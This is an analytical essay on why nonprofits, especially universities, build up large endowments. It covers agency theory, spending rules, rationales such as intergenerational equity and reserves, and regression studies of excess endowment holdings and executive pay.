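# Endowment accumulation in nonprofits and what it shows about organizations without owners

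## Organizations without owners and what happens to their surplus

A nonprofit, such as a charitable hospital, a private university or a museum, may earn more than it spends but may not pay the surplus to the people who control it. Economists and lawyers call this rule the non-distribution constraint. Shareholders in an ordinary company can hope to receive whatever remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers and lenders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its surplus stays in the organization and can grow large over a century of good years. Many universities, hospitals and foundations hold more wealth than their stated needs seem to require, and people have long disagreed about whether they should.

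An ownerless organization is one in which no one holds both the right to control it and the right to its surplus. Charities are the most familiar example, but *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, lists businesses under similar control. A foundation holds the controlling interest in the brewer Carlsberg, another owns the watchmaker Rolex, and the founders of the AI company Anthropic gave control of it to a trust whose trustees must advance the company's stated purpose. These organizations differ considerably in who may profit from them, but none has an owner in the full sense.

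### Control and the claim on what is left

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) analyze ownership in terms of residual claims. Every organization promises fixed or formula-based payments, such as wages, rent and interest, to most of the people it deals with. Its income is uncertain, so it differs from the total promised, and the people who contract for the right to the difference are the residual claimants. If a shop takes in 100 and owes 90, they get 10. If it takes in 85, they are short 5. Because savings and waste change what they receive, they have a reason to care how other people run the organization.

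Fama and Jensen divided control into four steps: proposing a decision, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result. In a corner shop, one person does all four and keeps the profit. In a large company, managers propose and carry out decisions, a board approves and checks them, and thousands of shareholders bear the financial result. An agency cost is the loss that arises when the people who run an organization pursue their own ends instead of its purpose. Fama and Jensen argued that an organization whose decision-makers do not bear the consequences survives only if it keeps proposing and carrying out decisions separate from approving and checking them.

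Nonprofits fit the thesis except that they have no residual claimants. Fama and Jensen thought this was why the nonprofit form exists. A donor to a soup kitchen with shareholders has little assurance that the money will buy soup, since it could as easily raise the dividend. Without shareholders, the donor doesn't have that worry. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann had made a related argument about customers in a 1980 article, which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* treats as the leading theory of the subject. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot compare prices or judge quality, and so has some reason to prefer a hospital without investors. Hansmann called the underlying problem contract failure.

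Both arguments concern where a nonprofit's surplus may not go, but neither identifies anyone who can demand that it go somewhere else. The non-distribution constraint allows a nonprofit to have a surplus and sets no deadline for spending it.

### Where a surplus dollar can go

A company with spare cash can pay a dividend, buy back its own shares, invest in its business, buy another business, or keep the cash. Managers have a motive to prefer the last three because, as Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), payouts to shareholders reduce the resources under managers' control and therefore their power. Jensen argued that shareholders and managers conflict most over payouts when a firm has a lot of free cash flow, which is the cash left after it funds its profitable investments.

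Shareholders' last resort against wasteful managers is that somebody can buy the company. Suppose a firm's business is worth 300 and it also holds 100 in cash that it has no use for. If investors expect the managers to waste half the cash, all the shares together will trade at about 350. A bidder can pay 370, replace the board, distribute the cash, and come out 30 ahead, while the old shareholders gain 20. The bidder need not care about good governance, because the idle cash makes the takeover profitable. Debt has a similar but milder effect, since interest payments force managers to pay out cash they might prefer to keep.

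Companies still hoard cash despite these pressures, as Jensen complained, but mature firms normally pay it out to shareholders. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a paper on how Jensen's article changed economists' view of corporate payouts, reports that firms in the distribution phase of their life cycle dominate the public equity markets by both value and earnings.

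A nonprofit has no such phase. It can spend a surplus on more services (extra patients, lower fees), higher pay, or new assets such as buildings and equipment, or it can invest the money. It can also give the money to another charity, which is its closest equivalent to a dividend. New services and buildings create running costs that continue after the good year ends, and the law limits pay. US tax regulations of 1998 define appropriate compensation for charity executives and penalize excess. Investing the money keeps every other choice open, so an endowment can grow without anyone having wanted a larger one.

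An endowment is wealth that an institution invests to pay for its work over many years. Part of it usually consists of restricted funds, which are gifts that donors required the institution to preserve. The rest is quasi-endowment, which the institution chooses to treat as endowment but could legally spend. The distinction matters here because quasi-endowment reflects the board's own preference. In *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, Fisman and Hubbard (2003) disregard the distinction because the universities and hospitals that hold most restricted funds can borrow against them and service the loans from the income. Their argument is fair about access to cash but weaker as a guide to motive, since a board that honours a donor's terms has not decided to hoard.

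### The accumulation identity

The growth of an endowment follows from simple bookkeeping. Write E for its value at the start of a year, R for the year's investment returns, G for gifts and other additions, and P for the payout, the amount the institution draws out. Then

next year's E = this year's E + R + G − P.

The payout rate is the year's payout divided by the endowment's current value, measured here at the start of the year. An endowment that starts at 100 units, earns a return of 8 percent, receives gifts of 1 percent and pays out 5 percent ends the year at 100 + 8 + 1 − 5 = 104. If these rates hold, it grows by 4 percent a year and doubles in about 18 years. The payout grows at the same rate, so the institution spends more every year while the gap between its payout and its endowment widens in absolute terms.

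With inflation at 3 percent, purchasing power grows slightly under 1 percent a year (1.04 divided by 1.03) and doubles in about 72 years.

| Year | Endowment in current money | Endowment in the money of year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 148 | 110 |
| 18 | 203 | 119 |
| 30 | 324 | 134 |
| 50 | 711 | 162 |

The right-hand column is the more relevant one, and it shows much less growth. Returns of 8 percent less a payout of 5 percent leave 3 percent, which only offsets inflation, so all the real growth in the example comes from gifts. Raising the payout to 6 percent would have kept the endowment at 100 in real terms indefinitely, instead of letting it grow by 62 percent over fifty years. The real growth also disappears if the institution's own costs rise by 4 percent a year instead of 3.

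The assumed rates are fairly close to those of American colleges in recent years. The annual NACUBO-Commonfund survey, run by an association of university business officers and an asset manager, found an average effective spending rate of 4.9 percent in fiscal year 2025. Chief Investment Officer's *In ‘Turbulent Year,’ University Endowments Report Average 10.9% Return* gives the same survey's ten-year average return as 7.7 percent a year. New gifts came to nearly $14 billion, according to Institutional Investor, which is about 1.5 percent of the assets surveyed. Together, these figures imply nominal growth of roughly 4.3 percent a year. The check is rough because it mixes a ten-year return with one year's gifts, and an average across institutions with a total in dollars.

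The investment adviser Cambridge Associates publishes a "net flow" rate, which is additions minus withdrawals as a share of the endowment, excluding investment returns. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns*, the average institution took out 5.1 percent and put in 2.9 percent, a net flow of −2.2 percent. Its *Endowment Radar Study 2025* (2026) found a mean of −3.2 percent for 76 private colleges. An endowment can grow despite a negative net flow if returns more than cover it, as in the worked example, which has a net flow of −4 percent and grows every year. Both publications count transfers to quasi-endowment as additions, along with gifts, so the 2.9 percent includes money that boards could have spent and chose to invest.

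### Who watches, and what they are paid for

Fisman and Hubbard identify government, the media, and donors as monitors of nonprofits, and the board may act on the donors' behalf. Fama and Jensen emphasize the board most. Because no outsider can buy a nonprofit, its managers are "immune from ouster (via takeover)", and a board of insiders and their friends would give donors little protection. Nonprofit boards therefore include few employees as voting members. They consist largely of substantial donors who serve without pay and approve their own successors. Universities also appoint presidents and deans for fixed terms and formally evaluate them when the terms end.

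All this is sensible protection against theft and favouritism. The best-known scandals are of that kind, not cases of a charity merely leaving money invested. Fisman and Hubbard describe the Bishop Estate, a Hawaiian charitable trust worth $10 billion in 1997, whose five trustees steered money into political donations and companies they owned. A journalist exposed the case. In 2000 prosecutors charged three former officials of Alleghany Health Education with diverting $52 million of charitable endowments.

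None of a nonprofit's monitors earns anything by getting it to spend idle money. An attorney general who pressed a museum to spend more would receive no share of the money, and board members are unpaid. A reporter can sell a story about a stolen endowment more easily than one about a large, well-managed endowment. Donors can stop giving, but they cannot take back what they gave, and as the endowment grows, the nonprofit depends less on their future gifts. Depositors in a mutual savings bank also play little part in running it, but each can withdraw money at will, which Fama and Jensen called a form of partial takeover or liquidation. Some donors would not withdraw their gifts even if they could. Fisman and Hubbard suspect that many gifts buy "fame in perpetuity", which requires an institution that lasts.

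Fisman and Hubbard also tested whether stronger public oversight goes with smaller endowments. They took 4,546 American charities that filed tax returns every year from 1987 to 1996 and measured each one's net assets in years of expenses. They then compared states by how many of eight legal powers, such as subpoenas and compulsory reports, the attorney general held over charities. They found no pattern. The median was 1.17 years of expenses in states with one power, 1.67 in states with four and 1.00 in states with seven. (This comparison omits the rows for no powers and all eight, which are identical in every figure, probably because of a copying error.) However, after controlling for industry, income and size, they found that charities in states with more powers drew a somewhat larger share of their revenue from gifts. Oversight may reassure donors about theft without affecting the size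 of the reserve. The evidence is weak, though, because the count of powers dates from 1974, the measure of wealth includes buildings, and strict states may have become strict because their charities misbehaved.

### The claim under test

The claim is that organizations nobody owns tend to keep money they don't have to spend. This can happen even without greedy managers, as long as there is a surplus, every alternative to keeping it causes some difficulty, and nobody profits by taking it out. A reserve can still be useful. As Fisman and Hubbard point out, a nonprofit has no shareholders to absorb a bad year, so without some other cushion the people it serves bear the loss.

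The best argument on the other side is that owners are not the only source of discipline. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* argues that a shared purpose can substitute for shareholder control by keeping managers honest and aligning employees with the mission. As evidence, it points to how well nonprofits do even in trades such as brewing and furniture, where customers can judge the goods for themselves. It also counts survival as a measure of success, citing a study in which 0.9 percent of for-profit hospitals closed each year, against about 0.2 percent of nonprofit ones. The closure rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because a large reserve also lets an organization outlast its mistakes. Nonprofits could therefore close less often because they accumulate surplus, even if purpose does not discipline them.

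Financial data provide better tests. The claim would be in doubt if nonprofits held no more than a reasonable model of their needs predicts, or if they raised payouts after good years as readily as they cut them after bad ones. It would also fail if companies with shareholders kept just as much when facing the same risks, because the absence of owners would then not explain the accumulation. It would need to be narrowed if payouts responded strongly to a legal minimum or a tax in some kinds of organization but not others.

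Recent figures give mixed evidence on whether colleges hoard their endowments. Cambridge Associates' *Annual Review of Endowments* reports that spending has grown much faster than endowment values since 2022, which is evidence against hoarding, but also that over the longer term most endowments have earned more than enough to replenish what they spent. In fiscal 2025 the colleges in the NACUBO-Commonfund survey withdrew $33.4 billion, nearly 11 percent more than the year before, while their average spending rate rose from 4.8 to 4.9 percent.

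## Why universities hold endowments, and how large they should be

Whether a college is hoarding depends on what its endowment is for, and universities have seldom explained this. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, reviewed the possible justifications and tested several of them against Yale's accounts. In 1967 dollars, Yale's endowment grew from $34 million in 1920 to $409 million in 1985. Yale estimated its long-run real return (after inflation) at 4.5 percent a year. Its withdrawals, minus the new money it added, exceeded that rate in only one of those 66 years. Some of the new money was presumably gifts that donors required Yale to keep. But about a third of the average university's endowment in 1985 was quasi-endowment, money the university had chosen to save and was free to spend, so much of the saving was the universities' own choice.

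### Fairness between generations

The usual defence of endowments is intergenerational equity, the idea that an endowment should serve future and present students equally well. Tobin (1974), in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?*, described trustees as "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He wrote that they assume their university will last forever and ask how much it can spend each year without ever having to spend less. Tobin was interpreting the trustees' outlook and, as Hansmann points out, did not clearly endorse it.

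Hansmann's main objection is that future students will probably be richer. Real output per head in the United States grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1929 to 1985. If that continues, saving for later students transfers money from poorer people to richer ones. It would be fairer to borrow now and let later students repay the debt through higher tuition.

A better argument for saving is that endowments grow faster than students' incomes. Over sixty years they had earned about 4 percent a year after inflation, roughly twice the growth rate of income per head. In Hansmann's model, a student's welfare depends on the income left after tuition, and an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. Suppose a family has an income of $100,000, the student's education costs $40,000, and the endowment covers $20,000 of it, so the family keeps $80,000. If incomes and costs grow by 2 percent a year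 and the subsidy stays at $20,000, a similar family 25 years later keeps about $118,000. A dollar saved today must grow to about $1.48 to do as much good for the later family. At 4 percent it grows to $2.67, so the university should save more.

However, the saved dollar may also achieve less if the university declines or better ways of teaching appear elsewhere. Discounting for this risk by 2 percent a year reduces the $2.67 to $1.62, which still favours saving. Discounting by 3 percent reduces it to $1.27, which means the university should spend the money now. The answer therefore depends on a rate that nobody can observe. Expected gifts also weaken the case for saving, since they will help later students anyway. Hansmann shows that, under the model's assumptions, paying out the same real amount every year is never the best policy.

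Some defenders of saving point out that the cost of education tends to rise faster than other prices. Hansmann replies that this is a reason to buy more education now. He also doubts that universities are well placed to move wealth between generations, since they can do so only among their own students and could instead use the money to help poor students today. Research and teaching are also investments in the future, so adding a dollar to the endowment makes sense only if stocks and bonds will return more than a laboratory or a well-taught student. Hansmann therefore rejects equity between generations as a justification for saving, though he accepts that trustees may still act on it.

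### Smoothing, tax and the reserve

Donations can arrive in lumps. Much of the growth in Yale's endowment in the 1920s and 1930s came from two donors and one fundraising campaign. A university that receives such gifts should spread the money over several years so that it does not hire people it must soon dismiss. Hansmann accepts this as a reason to hold gifts for a while, but it does not explain why universities keep them permanently, or why they add part of their ordinary gift income to the endowment when that income varies little from year to year.

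Universities' tax exemption gives them and their donors another reason to save. If a graduate plans to leave her university $100,000 in 20 years and her investments earn 4 percent after tax, she needs to set aside about $45,600 today. If she gives that sum to the university now and it earns 6 percent untaxed, the university will have about $146,000 after 20 years, at no extra cost to her. Hansmann thinks the exemption may have enlarged endowments but doubts that it explains them. Harvard and Yale were building theirs by the middle of the nineteenth century, before modern income taxes. An untaxed university can also reach a given target by saving less.

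The argument for a reserve is stronger. A nonprofit in trouble cannot sell new shares as a company can. A university's specialized buildings are poor security for a loan, and the university cannot quickly dismiss tenured professors or students halfway through a degree. Hansmann calculated how long Yale's endowment, then 4.4 times its annual budget, could replace all of the university's federal money, about a quarter of that budget. It could do so for twenty years while still paying for what it normally supported, or for about eight years if Yale could spend only the unrestricted part.

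Yet Hansmann doubted that universities built endowments mainly for this purpose, because their spending rules work against it. A university that spends a fixed percentage of its endowment spends less after the market falls, whereas a reserve should help it maintain its budget. Yale also made little use of its endowment as a reserve in the 1970s, when energy costs rose, government support stopped growing, and its budget stagnated in real terms for a decade. Its net withdrawals averaged only 2.21 percent of the endowment a year from 1971 to 1980, up from 1.28 percent in the previous decade. Hansmann was cautious about this evidence because share prices had fallen too, and a trustee could reasonably hesitate to sell investments that had lost nearly half their real value.

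### Reputation and independence

Graduates have an interest in their university's survival because its standing affects their own. A student might accept slightly higher tuition in return for some assurance that the degree will keep its value. An old college also has traditions that a new one cannot reproduce, so closing it would destroy more than teaching capacity. Hansmann takes these arguments seriously but questions whether they require very large reserves. Students get most of the benefit of college while they are enrolled, and he found few prominent private colleges that had disappeared because of financial hardship. Spending on good faculty may also protect a university's reputation better than saving.

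An endowment can also free a university from the influence of its current funders. Between 1700 and 1800 Harvard received 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature, which expected a say in the college's religious teaching. After public funding ended in the early nineteenth century, Harvard and Yale raised private endowments, which provided over 40 percent of their income by the 1840s. Influence over Harvard passed from the legislators to the Boston business families who had given the money.

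The idea that universities save to be independent of government fits later history less well. If it were right, they should have saved more as federal funding grew after the Second World War, but Yale's endowment shrank relative to its budget for three decades. Hansmann also considered whether an endowment lets one generation pass its values to the next, for instance by supporting a religious creed or free inquiry. That could justify saving if later generations would wrongly neglect those values, though whether it is good depends on the values.

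### Donors, staff and trustees

Some donors want a permanent memorial, and universities may keep even unrestricted gifts because donors like to see money preserved. Hansmann finds that donors' wishes explain only part of the accumulation. Few large American foundations received their money on condition that they preserve it, and most will never receive another gift, yet most have chosen to keep the capital intact. The preferences of the people who run them are a likely cause.

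Donors have little power to stop this. A graduate who requires the university to spend her gift immediately achieves nothing if the university then saves an equal amount that it would otherwise have spent. She could give to a different college, but a Harvard graduate is unlikely to consider Yale an equally good recipient.

Faculty and administrators benefit from a reserve that protects their jobs. But Hansmann notes that this would justify only enough savings to last until they leave, perhaps twenty years on average, and that professors often favour more spending. He finds the trustees' position more revealing, since most come from business and can judge an investment return more easily than the quality of a history department. Trustees are also blamed if the university fails financially, while others get the credit for its academic success. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have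 endowments?*, a 2011 post on an economics blog, adds that board members share in the prestige of a rich university, while current spending mostly benefits students and faculty. Hansmann also suspects that some universities simply copied older ones.

He thought the reserve, reputation, intellectual freedom and passing on values were better reasons for holding an endowment than equity, but he wasn't convinced that they were the actual reasons.

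### Models of the right size or rate

Tobin's account implies that a university should spend only what its endowment is expected to earn after inflation. If a $1 billion endowment earns 4.5 percent after inflation, as Yale's was expected to, the university can spend $45 million a year and preserve the endowment's purchasing power. A $20 million gift raises the sustainable payout to $45.9 million, but the university should not spend in anticipation of gifts that have not arrived. If the endowment instead loses a fifth of its value, the sustainable payout falls to $36 million and stays there until unusually good returns or new gifts replace the loss. Yale softened such changes by setting each year's spending at 70 percent of the previous year's amount plus 30 percent of what the 4.5 percent rule allowed. After the same loss, this formula would reduce the payout to $42.3 million in the first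 year and further in later ones.

The rule preserves whatever a university already has. It would recommend the same 4.5 percent for an endowment of $1 billion or $50 billion, so it cannot show that either is too large. Merton (1991), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds*, similarly criticized the common practice of treating the endowment as a university's only asset, which leads to almost the same advice for every university. Tuition, gifts, grants and costs matter too. In his model, the endowment also serves as a hedge against unexpected changes in the university's costs. For example, a university could buy houses near its campus, which would gain value if housing its faculty became more expensive.

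With such a hedge, the right response to a loss depends on its cause. If local house prices fall, the university's houses are worth less but its faculty also need less help with housing, so it may not have to cut much. If its shares and gifts fall together, the investments were a poor hedge and the university has to cut spending more. In 1976, the economist Fischer Black warned against considering an endowment separately from the people connected with it. He objected to the common view that a university can take big investment risks because it will exist for centuries. Muermann and Smetters (2019) explain in *Optimal Endowment Investing* that a government can tax later generations to recover from a bad decade, but a university cannot commit its future graduates to donate.

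In *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, Hoxby (2014) assumes that a university aims to add as much as possible to society's knowledge and skills. She compares it to a venture capitalist, who gives risky young businesses money and expertise in return for a share of the profits. A university invests in students and research that banks would not finance. Unlike the venture capitalist, it can't legally claim a share of its graduates' earnings, so it has to persuade them that they owe something to the next generation.

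A gift to the endowment, which the university must preserve, is worth little to it unless it continues to do good work, so graduates can give with more confidence. The restriction also makes each dollar less flexible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university that accepts no gifts as endowment raises $100 million, all of it fully useful. If half its gifts go to endowment, it might raise $140 million, but each dollar may be only 80 percent as useful, which is equivalent to $112 million. If all gifts go to endowment, it might raise $150 million at 60 percent, or $90 million. The best share in this example is somewhere between none and all. Hoxby draws curves for how the endowment share affects the amount raised and its usefulness, but doesn't estimate them.

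Hoxby concludes that no fixed spending percentage makes sense, because the right payout depends on the projects available. After a loss that leaves investments hard to sell, she would require new projects to meet a higher standard and consider dismissing staff with common skills. But she would be careful about closing a research group that had taken years to build, since rebuilding it quickly would be expensive. For the same reason, she would limit how much a university holds back when markets are booming. If financial assets keep growing as a share of everything the university has invested in, including people and research, she thinks it has probably made a mistake.

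In Gilbert and Hrdlicka's model, the size of a university's endowment depends on how productive its internal projects are. A university with excellent uses for money should spend it, and one with only mediocre uses should keep more in the market. A very large endowment is then somewhat embarrassing, because it suggests that the university lacks excellent projects to fund. Marginal Revolution notes that the list of top American universities has changed little in a century, which suggests that no expensive new idea has been worth running down an endowment for. A market loss doesn't make a good laboratory less productive, so the model would give a university reason to continue its best projects after a loss and cut the marginal ones.

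### What the donors may want

Muermann and Smetters argue that endowment managers' choices should be compared with what donors want, because donors provide the money and are the nearest thing an endowment has to shareholders. People who accuse managers of serving themselves usually compare those choices with some ideal of how the university should spend. If informed donors want a large, risky endowment, giving them one creates no agency cost.

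Muermann and Smetters model a university whose donors each benefit from what the others give and so are tempted to give less. The university announces how much risk it will take with the endowment, and the donors then decide on their gifts. Risk makes careful donors give more because it raises the expected value of an extra dollar. Suppose an extra dollar is worth one divided by the size of the endowment. With an endowment of 10, it is worth 0.10. If the endowment is equally likely to end up at 5 or 15, its expected value is the average of 1/5 and 1/15, or about 0.13. The risk itself makes donors worse off, but under fairly standard assumptions the larger gifts more than make up for it, even if the risky investment earns no more than cash on average. Muermann and Smetters therefore regard caution in a large endowment as a possible sign that its managers are neglecting the donors.

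They also found, in confidential data from colleges, that gifts per potential donor were higher where more of the endowment was in risky assets. That is consistent with their model, but colleges with generous donors may also be able to take more risk. Their argument is about how an endowment should invest, not how large it should be. It also depends on donors knowing what the university is doing, or on universities competing closely for their gifts, and Hansmann had good reasons to doubt that they do. Dead donors cannot object, and the public, whose taxes subsidize the gifts, may want something different.

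### The buffer after the federal cuts

Hansmann's calculation of what Yale would do without federal money was hypothetical in 1990. In 2025 the Trump administration withheld or cancelled funding for several universities, and the legal scholar Allison Tait returned to his article in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*. She identified students, donors and government as the three sources of pressure on a university, because all three can withdraw money. She argued that the justification for an endowment can change with circumstances, and that universities should now spend more of their endowments to protect themselves from outside demands, whatever they had intended when they saved the money.

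This answers one of Hansmann's objections, since a reserve can be useful even if nobody built it for that purpose. Tait is less convincing when she says that endowments helped universities through the 1970s, given how little Yale drew on its own. Her examples also show that an endowment does not free a university from its donors. Wealthy donors pushed to remove the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, both of which have large endowments. Under pressure from Washington, Harvard borrowed $750 million in April 2025 despite an endowment of about $53 billion. Tait considers debt an unsustainable way to finance a university.

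Universities can't spend all of this money freely, however. Tait reported in *The Political Economy of Elite Endowments* (2026) that about 25 percent of endowment income at Yale and Stanford, and about 20 percent at Harvard, was unrestricted. The rest must go to particular purposes, such as scholarships or professorships, which may not be the ones that lost federal support. Private equity, which is hard to sell quickly, made up 47 percent of Yale's investments and 39 percent of Harvard's in 2024. A university in trouble might have to sell these holdings at a discount, so its reserve is smaller than the published total suggests.

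Tait's later essay also develops Hansmann's point about trustees. Managers of private equity and hedge funds held 3 percent of board seats at the top thirty private universities in 1989 and 17 percent in 2017. She argues that people who measure success by investment returns may come to value growth above the university's mission, and may also have business interests in how the university invests. The figures show that finance has gained influence on these boards, but not that boards with more financiers spend less, as the explanation requires.

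### Why there is no agreed figure for enough

Treating the endowment as a reserve gives a target size more easily than the other justifications do, but only after somebody decides how long an emergency it should cover. In Hansmann's example, Yale loses its federal support and draws about a third of its budget from the endowment each year. A quarter of the budget replaces the federal money, and the rest covers what the endowment already paid for. At a real return of 4.5 percent, Yale would need an endowment of about 1.5 times its annual budget to last five years, 2.6 times to last ten, 4.3 times to last twenty and 7.4 times to last forever. In a sample of 206 well-endowed private colleges, the average endowment was about twice the annual budget, and four were more than 7.5 times. Whether those four were too large depends on whether one thinks a university should be able to do without federal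 money permanently.

The other approaches need information that universities do not have. Merton's approach requires a forecast of how investments will move with tuition, gifts and costs. Hoxby's requires a value for teaching and research, which she says universities do not try to calculate. She recommends rough estimates, but two honest estimates of the social value of a classics department could differ widely. A donor who wants a university to last for centuries and a student who wants lower tuition would disagree about the right endowment even if they accepted the same forecasts.

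Hansmann declined to say whether the big endowments were too large or too small, and thought it premature to limit them by law. He argued that even excessive endowments usually waste little, because the money goes into shares and bonds that finance productive businesses. Even if the economy as a whole loses little, students may pay higher tuition than necessary. Researchers who want to measure excess have had to estimate statistically how much an institution with given characteristics would need.

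## Measuring excess wealth and who gains from it

Researchers can measure excess wealth without settling what an endowment is for. They estimate how much organizations with similar budgets and risks usually hold, and count anything above that as excess. This requires a theory of which risks matter. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, used Fisman and Hubbard's theory to estimate the excess at thousands of American charities and to find out who benefited.

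Core and colleagues also argued against Hansmann's view that an excessive endowment wastes little. If a company holds too much cash, its shareholders can borrow against their shares and use the money elsewhere. Donors cannot borrow against a charity's endowment, so money that one charity doesn't need is unavailable to others that do.

### The endowment as a reserve

Fisman and Hubbard use the soup kitchen of Riverside Church in upper Manhattan as an example of a charity that needs a reserve. After the stock market fell in 2000 and 2001, more people needed meals just when donors had less to give. Donors could promise to cover any shortfall, but managers would have to ask them every time, and managers usually know more than donors about what the kitchen needs.

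However, managers can misuse a reserve more easily than donations they must spend on food at once. Donors who worry about this can give goods instead of money. Fisman and Hubbard mention a man who gave storm windows to his daughter's school because he was sure the school couldn't use them for anything else. But a school can't use such gifts to pay teachers in a bad year. In this account, a charity needs a larger reserve if its income fluctuates a lot, if it cannot borrow, or if wages are a small part of its costs, since Fisman and Hubbard assumed that wages are easy to cut. That assumption fits some charities poorly. Hansmann noted, for example, that a university cannot quickly dismiss tenured professors.

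Fisman and Hubbard compared 23 kinds of charity, from museums to housing groups. As expected, typical endowments were larger where income fluctuated more, and smaller where charities borrowed more or spent more on wages. Together, these three factors explained 43 percent of the variation in endowment size among the 23 kinds, although borrowing had no clear effect after accounting for the other two.

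They also cite a rule of thumb from the National Center for Nonprofit Boards that a charity should hold no more than two years' worth of expenses. Whether a typical charity follows it depends on how one measures its wealth. Fisman and Hubbard counted everything a charity owned, including buildings, minus its debts, while Core and colleagues counted only cash, savings and securities.

| Median endowment, in years of expenses | All net assets (Fisman and Hubbard, charities filing 1987–1996) | Cash, savings and securities (Core and colleagues, 1992–2001) |
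|---|---|---|
| Arts | 3.56 | 1.34 |
| Education | 2.41 | 1.06 |
| Human services | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Health | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The median educational institution exceeds the limit by the first measure and holds about half of it by the second. The second, narrower measure describes a reserve better, because a museum can't use its galleries to pay its guards. But it ignores debts. Core and colleagues note that hospitals issue tax-exempt bonds and add the proceeds to their endowments, so some of the wealth in the last column is borrowed.

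### The regression, and one museum

Core and colleagues took their data from tax returns. After removing grant-making foundations and faulty records, they had 41,752 annual returns from 8,727 organizations, most of them in health and education. They then estimated how an organization's endowment, measured in years of expenses, varied with its circumstances:

expected endowment = 7.34 + 11.56 × volatility − 0.41 × the natural logarithm of revenue − (0.49 + 6.75 × volatility, if the organization has borrowed in the past ten years).

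Volatility is the standard deviation of annual revenue over five years, divided by its average. The equation also adjusts for industry, year and state. The state adjustment replaces Fisman and Hubbard's count of each attorney general's powers. Core and colleagues left out the share of spending that goes to wages, because high wages might themselves be a sign that staff were benefiting from the endowment. An organization's excess endowment is its actual endowment minus its expected endowment.

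Suppose a museum has annual revenue and expenses of $20 million each. Its revenue has a standard deviation of $4 million, so its volatility is 0.2. It has never borrowed and holds $80 million in cash and securities, or 4 years of expenses. Leaving aside the adjustments, which Core and colleagues did not publish, its expected endowment is 7.34 + 2.31 − 6.89 = 2.76 years of expenses, or about $55 million, so its excess is about $25 million.

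If the museum had taken out a mortgage nine years ago, its expected endowment would fall by 0.49 + 1.35 = 1.84 years, to about $18 million, and the excess would rise to $62 million. The adjustment is there because a museum that can borrow needs less savings. But an old mortgage is a crude sign of whether it can borrow today, and a large endowment also makes borrowing easier, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Core and colleagues repeated their tests without the borrowing variable and reached the same conclusions.

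A large gift can reduce a nonprofit's measured excess by making its revenue more volatile. Suppose that the museum has never borrowed and that its revenue was exactly $20 million in each of four years. In the fifth, a donor gives an extra $20 million, which the museum invests. Its volatility jumps from zero to at least 0.33, and its expected endowment rises by more than three and a half years of expenses, or about $70 million. Its excess therefore falls by about $50 million, even though it is $20 million richer. When the gift drops out of the five-year window used to measure volatility, the same money starts to count as excess.

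The measure is therefore much better suited to averaging over thousands of charities than to judging any one of them. Even with all its adjustments, the equation accounts for only 23.7 percent of the variation in endowments. The typical gap between actual and expected endowment is about 3.8 years of expenses, so the museum's excess is unremarkable with or without the mortgage. Some of that gap may be hoarding, and some reflects needs that the equation leaves out. The benchmark is also an average of what charities hold, so if they all hoarded to the same degree, none would show any excess.

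### What the charities with an excess did

A charity might hold more than the equation predicts because it is saving for a new building or program. Its donors might watch its managers closely enough to trust them with more money. Or the managers might be building up the endowment for their own benefit. Core and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart.

A charity that is saving for a building should eventually spend the money. Core and colleagues followed charities from the year they first entered the top quarter by excess endowment. After one year, 75 percent were still there. Of the 923 charities they could observe after five years, 62 percent were in the top quarter. The corresponding figure was 39 percent in an earlier study of companies with unusually large cash holdings. The median company in that study held cash equal to 6.5 percent of its other assets, while the median charity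 held 47 percent. These findings favour the claim that organizations without owners keep more, though companies can sell new shares in a crisis, so they need less cash.

Over two years, charities that soon left the top quarter increased their program expenses by about 16 percent of total expenses more than charities outside the top quarter did, and their investment in buildings and equipment was about 10 percent of expenses higher. Charities that stayed in the top quarter showed no extra growth in either. Core and colleagues concluded that growth explains few of the large endowments. But part of the contrast between the two groups comes from the method, because heavy spending shrinks a charity's endowment relative to its expenses, which alone is likely to move it out of the top quarter. The persistence of large endowments is better evidence, but it does not show whether charities are hoarding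 or keeping a permanent reserve, which would also be expected to persist.

In their remaining tests, Core and colleagues examined whether charities with an excess were better or worse run. Charities in the top quarter by excess devoted 1.77 percentage points less of their spending to charitable programs, as opposed to administration and fundraising, after adjustments for size, industry and other factors. Their chief executives earned about 8 percent more. Both results are evidence against the idea that these charities had unusually watchful donors.

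The published results differ a little from those in Core, Guay and Verdi's *Agency problems of excess endowment holdings in not-for-profit firms* (2004), an earlier draft that covered fewer years.

| | 2004 draft | 2006 article |
|---|---|---|
| Annual returns used for the benchmark | 29,297 | 41,752 |
| Variation the benchmark accounts for | 20 percent | 23.7 percent |
| Chief executive's pay, top quarter against the rest | 6 percent higher | 8 percent higher |
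| Pay of officers and directors, as a share of expenses | 0.38 points higher | 0.40 points higher |
| Share of expenses spent on programs | 1.66 points lower | 1.77 points lower |

For a museum with expenses of $20 million, the difference in program spending is about $354,000 a year and the difference in officers' and directors' pay is about $80,000. An extra 8 percent on the average chief executive's pay of $203,000 is about $16,000. These sums are small compared with an excess endowment of $62 million.

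### Other readings of the figures

A larger endowment also takes more work to run. Core and colleagues adjusted pay for a charity's expenses but deliberately not for its excess assets, so even fair pay for looking after those assets counts as a sign of trouble. Administrative costs have the same problem. If the museum paid half a percent a year to manage its $62 million and recorded the fees as administration, they would come to about $310,000, most of the $354,000.

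Low program spending could also be a cause of measured excess endowment rather than a result of it. A manager who neglects programs reduces the charity's total expenses, which makes its endowment larger when measured in years of expenses. In their 2004 draft, Core and colleagues addressed this by predicting the endowment in dollars instead, and the results held. They also considered whether rich charities pay more because they hire better managers. They thought this unlikely because these charities spent a smaller share of their money on programs, but that is evidence against it only if program spending measures good management.

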